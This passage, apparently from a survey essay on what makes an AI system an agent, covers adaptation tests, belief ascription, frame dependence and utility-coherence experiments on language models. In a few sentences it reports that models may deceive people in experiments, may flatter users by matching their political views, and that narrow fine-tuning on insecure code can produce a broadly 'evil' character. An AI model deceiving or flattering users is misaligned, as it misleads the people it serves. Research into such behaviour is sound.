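This matters less for agency, because a system that adapts by drawing on text about how people adapt is still adapting. But it may not adapt to changes that nobody has written about. An experimenter should therefore let the model discover the change from the results of its own actions. For example, the experimenter could swap the effects of two tools used by a flight-booking agent, without renaming them, and compare the agent with an identical copy whose tools hadn't changed. The experimenter could then arrange for the flight to be booked whatever the agent does, and see whether the agent stops trying to book it. To test sensitivity to value, the experimenter could make a stopover useless to the traveller and see whether the agent stops paying extra for it.

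Starting a new conversation with no saved notes would show where the adaptation is stored. If the adaptation disappears, it was stored in the context, not the weights. The running system would still be an agent, just as a person who forgets a lesson was still able to learn it. If the system fails all these tests even though the changes are large and it has had time to notice them, the case for calling it an agent rests on its training process, as with the chess network.

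### Adapting without coherent preferences

The proof that the algorithms work assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but the definition doesn't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses a more general "rationality relation" to specify how each decision rule depends on the mechanisms it responds to, and maximising expected utility is one such relation.

A system can adapt to changed consequences without having coherent preferences. Yudkowsky's pizza buyer has preferences that run in a circle, but if the seller started handing over mushroom whenever someone asked for onion, the buyer would learn to ask for something else. If each swap cost $50 instead of a penny, the buyer would probably stop. The program that spends its whole budget on bread makes coherent purchases but doesn't adapt. If the shop's "bread" button began to deliver soap, the program would keep pressing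 it.

Adaptation still requires some preferences. If the mouse began choosing at random whenever the ice changed, its rule would have changed, but the change would serve no goal. A change counts as an adaptation, as Miehling and colleagues use the term, only if we can say what it makes better. This requires a preference between at least two outcomes in the situation at hand, which is much less than a complete and transitive ranking of every lottery.

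MacDermott and colleagues treat coherence and adaptation as separate dimensions of agency. They identify a system's goal by the changes it adapts to. For example, a language model that adjusts its answers to each user's political views might have the goal of pleasing the user. Coherence is how similar the goal is from one decision to the next. A language-model agent could adapt well at every step of a long task but score low on coherence if it pursued a different goal at each step.

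## Internal beliefs, goals and the mechanisms that keep them consistent

Two programs can play a game identically but work in different ways. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah imagines two perfect tic-tac-toe players. The planner reads the rules and the position, works through every way the game could continue, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The table player looks up the position in a list that gives a move for each one. Nobody could tell them apart by playing against them, but intuitively only the planner is trying to win.

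If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the planner reads the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. Only the planner is an agent by the adaptation test. Some goal guided the choice of the table's moves, as with the thermostat and its designers, but Shah points out that this goal need not be inside the system.

But someone could add a second table for the reversed game, and more tables for any other rules an experimenter might try. The two players would then behave identically in those games too. If only the planner is an agent even then, agency must depend partly on what happens inside a system. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* allows for this by distinguishing behavioural goal-directedness from "mechanistic" goal-directedness, which concerns how a system represents and uses a goal.

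### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a formal definition of agency that refers to internal states. They ask whether ascribing beliefs and goals to a system is consistent with how its internal states change, whereas Dennett asks whether the ascription improves predictions. Their work builds on *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which gives similar conditions for systems that form beliefs but don't act.

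The observer starts with a complete description of a machine: its internal states, how each input changes them, and the output it gives in each state. The observer then supplies a decision problem with hidden states, which the machine can't observe directly. The problem specifies how hidden states and actions affect what happens next, and what reward they bring. (Its technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.) Finally, the observer assigns a belief b to each of the machine's states, giving a probability for every hidden state. The machine and the problem together count as an agent if two conditions hold:

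- The beliefs update by Bayes' rule. After action a and input s, the machine must move to a state whose assigned belief is b′(h′) = Σ P(h′ and s given h and a) × b(h) / P(s given b and a), summed over the hidden states h.
- In every state, the output is the action that maximises expected total reward given the assigned belief, with later rewards counting for less.

A wildlife camera with three states can meet both conditions. Its microphone picks up a bird call from the left, a call from the right, or silence each minute:

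| State | Output | After a call from the left | After a call from the right | After silence | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rest | Go to B | Go to C | Stay in A | The nest is equally likely to be on either side |
| B | Point left | Stay in B | Stay in B | Stay in B | The nest is on the left |
| C | Point right | Stay in C | Stay in C | Stay in C | The nest is on the right |

The observer supposes that a bird nests on one side of the camera and stays there. Each minute, the bird calls from the nest with probability 0.5. The camera scores 1 for each minute it points at the nest, −2 for each minute it points away, and 0 for each minute it rests.

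Suppose the camera is in state A and hears a call from the left. This would be impossible if the nest were on the right, so the probability that the nest is on the left becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1,

which matches state B. Silence is equally likely wherever the nest is, so it leaves the belief unchanged, and the camera does stay in A. The outputs are also optimal. In state A, pointing left has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so resting is better. In state B, pointing left earns 1 for certain. The camera's direction affects neither the nest nor the calls, so later rewards don't change the best choice.

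The beliefs must be consistent but not necessarily correct. If there are really two nests, a camera in state B will ignore the one on the right forever. In the observer's decision problem, a call from the right is then impossible, so the definition doesn't constrain how the camera responds to one.

Now suppose that silence always sends the camera back to A and a call always turns it towards the sound. The original interpretation fails, because a minute of silence should not erase a belief about where the nest is. But if the observer chose a different problem, in which the bird picks a side at random every minute, the new camera would meet both conditions. As *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out, the observer chooses the interpretation, not the system.

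The definition doesn't distinguish between the two tic-tac-toe players, because it doesn't depend on how a machine arrives at its output. Both can store the current position and output a best move for it, so both count as agents relative to the game.

Shah's utility function also makes this definition easy to satisfy. For any machine whose current state and input completely determine its next state, the observer can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state, treat the machine as certain of it, and reward only the output the machine gives. Both conditions then hold, even for a rock with one state and one output. The definition can therefore rule out a particular interpretation of a system, but it can't show that a rock isn't an agent.

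It also requires exact updating, so a program that rounds its probabilities will usually fail under the interpretation its programmer intended. Biehl and Virgo chose these conditions for precision rather than realism, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

### Behaving as if

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret a system's outward behaviour without reference to its internal states. They aim to define exactly what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether "true" agency requires something more. They think a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if sceptics are right that it isn't really one.

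In this account, an observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment in which an event called success may occur at any step, though the system may not be able to tell when it does. If the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once, the observer may treat it as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. Such an interpretation is optional, and there are usually many possible ones.

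In one example, a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X. Otherwise it enters situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. Since only the first success counts, the best action is B, even though the system is probably in X. An observer could explain this behaviour by saying that the system now believes it is in Y, or by saying that it believes it is probably in X, where there is nothing left to achieve.

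McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system is deterministic if and only if its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in some environment. This imagined environment works like Shah's utility function, because any departure from what the system does ruins its chance of success. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they use this result to question whether it is possible in principle to distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

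This is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues than it may seem, because their method compares how well explanations predict, rather than testing whether an interpretation exists. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework lacks a way to identify the more useful interpretations, and that this gap is crucial. They suspect the answer lies in limits on a system's memory and computing power.

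Memory limits create a problem for any definition of an agent that requires correct belief updating. Suppose a driver needs to take the second exit but can't remember whether the first has already gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Turning off with probability 0.5 at each exit succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that a system can do as well as its memory allows even if no interpretation gives it beliefs that meet their definition of Bayesian updating.

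### Mechanisms that keep goals from conflicting

Both approaches assign beliefs and goals together, as a set that is already consistent. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that this makes coherence a requirement for agency, which other accounts do not. If beliefs and goals are whatever best fits a pattern of behaviour, the pattern must be fairly coherent before anyone can ascribe them. But if they are real internal states, nothing guarantees that they will be consistent. For example, The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude uses unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement is true.

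Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), therefore proposes that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified. The more sophisticated these mechanisms are, the more of an agent the system is in this respect. Shea uses "coherence" more loosely than the axioms do, to mean that a system doesn't undermine its own aims. For example, a person at a buffet who wants both to eat a lot and to have their friends' respect needs a fairly stable way of weighing one against the other.

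Suppose a flight-booking agent pays $40 extra to shorten the outward trip by an hour, then lengthens the return trip by an hour to save $10. The traveller has spent an extra $30 and gained no time. Either choice could make sense on its own, and the agent may be very good at finding flights. If it recorded that an hour is worth $25 and checked this figure before every purchase, it would make neither choice. Shea thinks systems need such mechanisms for keeping their choices consistent more as they become better at choosing and controlling their behaviour, because they have more ways to work against themselves.

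A system can have these mechanisms and still violate the axioms. The person at the buffet, for example, may usually show restraint but sometimes fail. Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps is another such mechanism, and an agent that follows it can still have incomplete preferences. A system can also satisfy the axioms without any of these mechanisms. The program that spends its whole budget on bread has no conflicts to resolve, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it can resolve them.

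Shea's account has an advantage over the original proposal because it explains how the inconsistent shopper could be more of an agent than the bread program. But a mechanism for consistency isn't enough for agency. A database that rejects contradictory entries has one but pursues no goals. So Shea treats consistency mechanisms as an addition to mechanisms for pursuing goals.

An experimenter who can see inside the flight-booking agent could change the recorded value of an hour to $50 and check whether it starts paying for shorter flights. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about their goals.

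### Profiles instead of a single score

If agency has several components, a system may have a lot of one and little of another. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: in its minimal form, the system seeks out or maintains certain states in many situations, so that ascribing goals helps to predict it.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without anyone prompting it and, at a higher level, relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
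- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without someone else having to carry out its suggestions.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's account may require the ability to reflect on those reasons.

A language model that only produces text can have goals in the minimal sense but lacks efficacy. Giving it a payment tool adds efficacy without changing its weights. A person who can move only their eyes has very little efficacy but is still an agent and scores high on the other dimensions.

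Dung's account does separate the tic-tac-toe players. Ascribing the goal of winning helps predict both, so both have minimal goal-directedness. A higher level requires a system to represent the value of outcomes separately from how actions lead to them, and to use both representations to choose its actions. The planner does this, while the table contains only moves.

On the planning dimension, Dung counts sensitivity to the usefulness of intermediate steps only if the system has learned it, because planning should involve some flexibility. Strangely, a planner whose programmer wrote its search procedure and rules would get no credit for planning, even though it examines every possible continuation, while a chess network trained by reinforcement learning could get credit without searching at all.

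In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton also describe agents by profiles, with more emphasis on how the parts work together. They list seven capacities: representing the environment and the available actions, having goals, combining these to form expectations of value, choosing on that basis, planning and monitoring a series of actions, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less independently. They call the set a "functional kind" because together the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances.

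On this account, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a low agency profile, since it can't plan. So does a robot vacuum that learns a map of a room and starts up when it detects dust. Both are still fundamentally different from a grain of sand in a current, even one that happens to follow the same path. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic feature of agency, a fixed response to a stimulus, and the thermostat seems to belong in the same category.

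Chai and Railton consider learning from action central to agency. They praise AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, for discovering moves that no human had taught it. A chess network with fixed weights keeps what it learned this way but can't learn more, so it would have a lower agency profile than the system that produced it. A language-model agent can still learn within a session, although people usually set its final goals.

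Neither list includes coherence as a separate item. Planning requires some coherence, because the steps of a plan have to serve the same end. But a system could plan each task well and still weigh time against money differently in every plan, as the flight-booking agent did. Shea's proposal would add a dimension that neither profile measures directly.

### Whether the inside matters in its own right

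A behaviourist can accept most of this evidence and still deny that internal structure is part of what agency is. Shah called the planner goal-driven because its goal predicts what it will do under new rules. On this view, looking inside the planner is useful because nobody can test every situation, and finding a search procedure is good evidence about how the planner will behave in the untested ones. If a planner and a system that does not plan would behave alike in all possible situations, that internal difference would never affect what they did.

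The lookup-table player is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because nobody could build such a table for chess. A program of practical size that plays well in unfamiliar positions must use some regularity in the game, even if it doesn't search. Behaviour across a wide enough range of situations therefore limits what mechanisms a system could contain.

Still, behaviour can be evidence of agency without being all there is to it. Whether internal structure matters also depends on why someone is asking. An operator who wants to know what a booking agent will do next can use its internal structure just to make predictions. Dung also asks whether agency contributes to a system's moral status, and someone interested in that question might reasonably care whether anything inside the system represents a goal, even if the answer made no difference to how the system behaves.

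Shea's mechanisms matter on either view, because we would expect systems with and without them to handle new conflicts differently. Two booking agents might make identical purchases as long as they only have to choose between price and speed, even if one applies a general rule for trade-offs and the other repeats a list of approved bookings. If a traveller then asks for lower emissions as well, the first agent can use its rule to weigh the new aim consistently against the others, but the second can't do this from its list.

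## How the verdict depends on the description of the system

Looking for a goal inside a flight-booking agent requires deciding what counts as the agent. It could be the neural network, the program that runs the network in a loop, or both together with the traveller who approves each purchase. Testing for agency also requires deciding how finely to divide outcomes, which variables a utility function may depend on, and which changes to make to the system's surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement of agency requires such decisions.

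### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its behaviour in light of them. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and the four choices together form a reference frame.

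A thermostat's boundary could enclose just the box on the wall, the box and the heater, or the whole heating system and the resident who sets the dial. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model of the house. If the model includes the resident turning up the dial, the heater comes on because of the resident. If the model starts from a fixed set point, the action seems to begin with the thermostat.

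It is too easy to ascribe goals to a system. A working thermostat seems to aim at 20°C, but so does a broken one that always outputs "20°C". A rock could even be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as that ascribing a goal must be useful.

If any change in output counts as adaptation, a thermostat adapts whenever it switches the heater on or off, but if only a change in its rule counts, it never adapts. Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent by itself because its rule never changes. Some of the same researchers showed in 2023 that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour are relevant.

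Since an agent must meet all four conditions, a different choice about one of them can reverse the verdict. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't define a reference frame exactly or formally prove that agency depends on one. Their examples show that people can plausibly make each choice in more than one way, but someone could accept this and still think some choices are better than others.

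### How the boundary changes the best policy

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can count as part of the environment or part of the agent, and that the optimal policy can depend on which we choose.

In a simplified version of Jiang's example, a program chooses one of two coins to toss and then bets on the result. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 60% of the time. The full image shows how the coin has landed, but the shrunken image doesn't.

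- If the shrinking step is part of the environment, the agent never sees the result. Its best policy is to choose coin A and bet on heads, which wins 90% of the time.
- If the shrinking step is part of the agent, the agent receives the full image. Its best policy is to look at the coin and bet accordingly, which always wins, so it doesn't matter which coin it chooses.

Suppose the program always chooses coin A and bets on heads. If we value only winning, it is a perfect maximiser under the first boundary, but under the second it needlessly loses one bet in ten. The difference also matters in practice, since a program that can't see the result would learn nothing about which coin to choose by imitating a player who can. That player has no reason to prefer either coin.

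The program wins 90% of its bets wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang notes that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, since we can measure it just by running the program. The boundary affects only how that reward compares with the best possible one, but the coherence proposal relies on this comparison.

### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on the description. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for going left and 3 for going right. The actor goes left, and the actual reward is 4.

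Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising the critic's prediction, so its utility is 5. They model the critic as minimising its prediction error, so its utility is minus the squared error, −(4 − 5)² = −1. Their test looks for policies that adapt when their consequences change, and it finds two agents. If going left led somewhere else, the critic would have a reason to change its predictions, but the actor would change its behaviour only if those predictions changed.

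A coarser model leaves out the predictions and includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward. It contains a single agent, which acts to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

They reject another model, which includes the predictions but treats only the critic as an agent. It implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, which is false of the actor and critic together. So even if several descriptions are acceptable, others can be wrong, and experiments can help show that they are.

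Kenton and colleagues also give advice on choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and change each one. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. These rules exclude some frames but don't determine how much detail to include. Omitting a variable can change what the goal seems to be. For example, a model of the mouse on the ice that left out the cheese would imply that the mouse valued being in a particular square for its own sake.

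### Splitting a policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it

A system's goal can remain uncertain even if everyone agrees on the system's boundary and knows exactly how it would behave in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R).

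Suppose someone always takes cake when offered a choice between cake and fruit. At least four descriptions fit:

| Description | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable option |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the less valuable option |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the values are |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes the more valuable option, except when there is cake |

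All four descriptions predict that the person will take the cake every time. Friends who know the person is trying to eat healthily would probably choose the last one.

Choosing the simplest description does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that the rational, anti-rational and no-goal descriptions are always about as simple as the simplest description that fits.

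The shortest program that produces a fitting combination of planner and values can be extended to produce any of the three descriptions by adding two short steps. The first applies the planner to the values, which gives the policy. The second turns the policy into the chosen description, as Shah's construction does for the rational one. Each of the three is therefore at most a few steps longer than the shortest possible description.

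We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible description from its opposite. If the friends are right about the cake, we could reverse the sign of every value and have the planner reverse them back before choosing. This makes the program only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that accounting for running time doesn't solve the problem.

The claim that the sensible description is more complex than the other three is only a conjecture. The sensible description has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, and the policy doesn't contain that information. People also disagreed about which choices were rational when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked them about the Allais paradox in 1974, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The proof about the simple descriptions also assumes a programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign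 are short. One could invent a language that made the sensible description shortest, but that would build the answer into the language.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use simplicity to identify agents, because a description with no goal is always available and nearly as simple as any other. More observations of behaviour wouldn't help, because the rival descriptions all predict the same behaviour. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such descriptions "prediction-identical". The choice between them still matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the cake eater, since offering more cake would help on the rational description and do harm on the weak-willed one. In physics, the choice between two theories that made all the same predictions wouldn't matter in practice.

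Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

Evidence about a system's internal workings can also help identify its goal. Suppose Alice has a strong hand in poker, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She might want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice's algorithm estimates the odds from the cards and calls when a win is likely, that suggests the first motive, while estimating them from Bob's behaviour and calling when a loss is likely suggests the second. But to read the algorithm this way, we have to know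 what its internal variables stand for.

### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score such as maximum entropy goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of it.

Goals can always be more specific. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. To tell such goals apart, an observer would need to define each precisely and find situations in which they lead to different behaviour, which is rarely practical outside simple examples.

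Other agents make measurement harder. Suppose two mice are competing for a piece of cheese, and one of them heads the wrong way. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. This conclusion is broad for an experiment on networks that only sorted points into groups. The experiment also used only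 raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera could distinguish differently trained language models by their internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to run AI systems in realistic simulations and observe features of their behavior, such as persistence. But researchers would still need a reference frame, because they would have to decide what the system was persisting in.

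### Why relative does not mean arbitrary

A property can be relative to a frame and still be objective. For example, a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Similarly, whether a thermostat meets the conditions for agency is a matter of fact once we have chosen the boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and the relevant changes. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but their examples don't establish this.

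The comparison with velocity is limited because physics has exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, while there is no comparable rule for converting a verdict about an actor and a critic into one about the system they form.

We can also rank frames by how well they help us predict, which Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest as a possible way to choose between them. A frame that includes a chess program's moves and the result of the game will help the program's opponent predict much better than one that treats each transistor as a possible agent. If Dennett is right that useful patterns are real, two frames can each pick out a real pattern, so the actor and critic can really be two agents at one level of detail and one agent at another. But prediction can't settle every dispute, since the four descriptions of the cake eater predict equally well.

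Another way to depend less on any single frame is to check whether the verdict stays the same across many reasonable ones. The rock that blocks a pipe fails the adaptation test whether or not we count the pipe as part of the system, and it passes only if we include the plumber who chose it. A person passes in almost any reasonable frame. The verdict on the thermostat is fragile because it depends on whether switching a heater counts as adaptation. People may disagree about which frames are reasonable, but they can at least report which choices would change the verdict.

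*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different worry, that if a system needs an outside agent to define its boundary, that agent seems to need another one, and so on forever. One way to stop the regress is to require agents to set their own boundaries, as a living cell does by building its membrane. But it may be enough to say that observers choose which boundary to study without creating the system inside it. For example, a heating system works the same way whether or not anyone asks if it is an agent.

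### Candidate agents in a language-model system

People often ask whether "the model" is an agent, but a language-model system contains several candidates, each with its own actions, outcomes and possible goals:

| Candidate | Actions | Outcomes | Candidate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | Giving each possible next token a probability | How the text continues | Predicting text accurately, or whatever else training rewarded |
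| Character | Answers, promises and refusals | What the user learns or does, or how a story ends | What the character seems to want, such as helping the user |
| Model with tools | Searches, bookings and payments | Flights booked and money spent | The trip the traveller asked for, or a low price |
| Group of copies | Messages between copies and their combined tool calls | The state of a shared project | The shared task, or each copy's own part of it |
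| Training process | Changes to the network's weights | Scores on training tasks | Higher scores |

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss which of the entities associated with a language model might have a mind. Much of this debate also bears on agency. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that the bare network is the right candidate, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent description fits all of its behaviour. There is also a question about whether to count the separate random step that usually picks the next token, using the network's probabilities, as part of the network. The network chooses words if we include that step, but otherwise it only produces numbers.

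The same network can produce characters with opposite goals. If it writes both sides of a chess game, each player may be trying to win, but "it wants White to win" would describe the network poorly. Characters can still be quite stable. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly consistent "evil" character in unrelated conversations. They have also found patterns of internal activity that correspond to such characters. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that the relevant entity is a character, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations.

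For a model with tools, one running conversation is a natural choice of system. The computer chip is a poor choice because one chip can process many conversations, and a single conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on stored internal results from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a relatively small model, predicting the token after the 101st draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens. But if a booking agent works over several days and starts a new conversation each morning, its saved notes may be the main connection between those conversations, so the notes should count as part of the system.

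It may also be unclear whose goal the model with tools is pursuing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. If a model deceives people to achieve an aim that an experimenter gave it, the instruction may fully explain the aim. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour rules this out. This is a demanding standard, since a human travel agent also gets a destination from the customer and is still an agent. The standard matters more for deciding who is responsible for the goal than whether the system pursues it.

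A group of copies of an AI system might form one agent or many. Kenton and colleagues' method would treat the copies as a single agent if they all valued the same outcome. Copies with different instructions may work against one another. If the copies decide by majority vote, the group's preferences can form a cycle even though each copy's preferences are coherent, as with Alice, Bob and Carol. An observer who includes only one copy in the description of the system could miss a goal that arises from messages between copies.

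The training process can pass the adaptation test even if the finished network does not, as with the chess network. But the training process's goal may differ from the goals of the characters and tool-using systems it produces.

Mixing up these candidates can make coherent choices look incoherent. Suppose an experimenter asks a network to play a cautious traveller, who prefers a refundable ticket to a cheaper one, and then a bargain hunter, who prefers the cheaper one. If the experimenter attributes both choices to the network and counts only the tickets as outcomes, no utility function fits both choices. Yet each character may be consistent. The experimenter therefore has to decide whose choices to test before counting violations of the axioms.

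## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Once experimenters have decided whose choices to test, a language model is convenient to study because it will answer thousands of questions about what it prefers. Andrews recommends giving the model one role per batch of questions and checking for consistency only within that role. Most experimenters question the default assistant that users talk to and give it no tools, so their results mainly concern its answers to hypothetical questions.

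### From answers to utilities

The usual method is a forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and ask a language model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the model's answers can vary, the researchers ask each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and record how often it picks each outcome.

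They then look for utilities that would explain these frequencies. In their random-utility model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1, the kayak has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), so the language model should choose the fall in poverty about 73% of the time.

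A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the answers. The experimenters then check whether these utilities predict the answers to pairs left out of the fitting. Shah's utility function could not pass this check, since it predicts nothing new. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to fit and almost 125,000 possible pairs, so accurate predictions are hard to achieve.

A close fit to a utility function is also evidence of transitivity, since no single ranking could fit choices that contained many cycles. But the method assumes completeness, because the language model has to pick an outcome even if it has a preferential gap. Choices between guaranteed outcomes can't test independence, which concerns lotteries, and Andrews points out that continuity has no content for a finite set of options.

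Some language models answer "A" to certain questions whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. They average the answers from the two orders, which turns such answers into a tie, and find that the utilities then fit much better. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way. To tell indifference from a gap, an experimenter would have to improve one of the outcomes slightly, like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, and see whether that breaks the tie.

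### The claim that coherence rises with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 outcomes. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable models chose the same outcome more consistently when the experimenters repeated a question or reversed the order of the outcomes. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. For more capable models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately.

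Mazeika and colleagues treat the first of these results as a sign of growing completeness. This is questionable, because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences but would score badly on a measure of decisiveness. If "always A" expresses indifference, as they argue, then a model that answers this way can still have complete preferences.

Researchers tested expected utility more directly by including lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The same trend held when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as how likely each candidate was to win a presidential election.

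Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on open-ended questions instead of forced choices. For example, they asked models which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, let them name any painting, and checked whether the answer was the one with the highest fitted utility. Across questions of this kind, the largest models gave the highest-utility answer just over 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore only partly predict how these models answer open-ended questions.

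### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, designed a separate test for each von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer:

- Completeness: the model chooses twice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, with the options in a different order each time. It fails if it declines to compare them or changes its choice.
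- Transitivity: it compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.
- Continuity: it chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10, while the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5. It should switch to the gamble only once.
- Independence: it compares two lotteries, and then compares them again after the experimenters have mixed the same third lottery into both.

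Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. This held across several families of models.

Tak and colleagues told the model to maximise its monetary gain in the tests of continuity and independence, so these tests partly measure how well it does arithmetic and follows instructions. In the continuity example, the gamble is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, where p is the chance of $30. A model that follows the instruction only has to calculate this average and switch when p passes one half. But reasoning models also tended to maximise expected money in later tasks that gave them no goal.

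A model's answer can be only loosely connected to anything like a preference. When Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had to choose between $20 and $30, it concluded in its recorded reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then it chose the $30.

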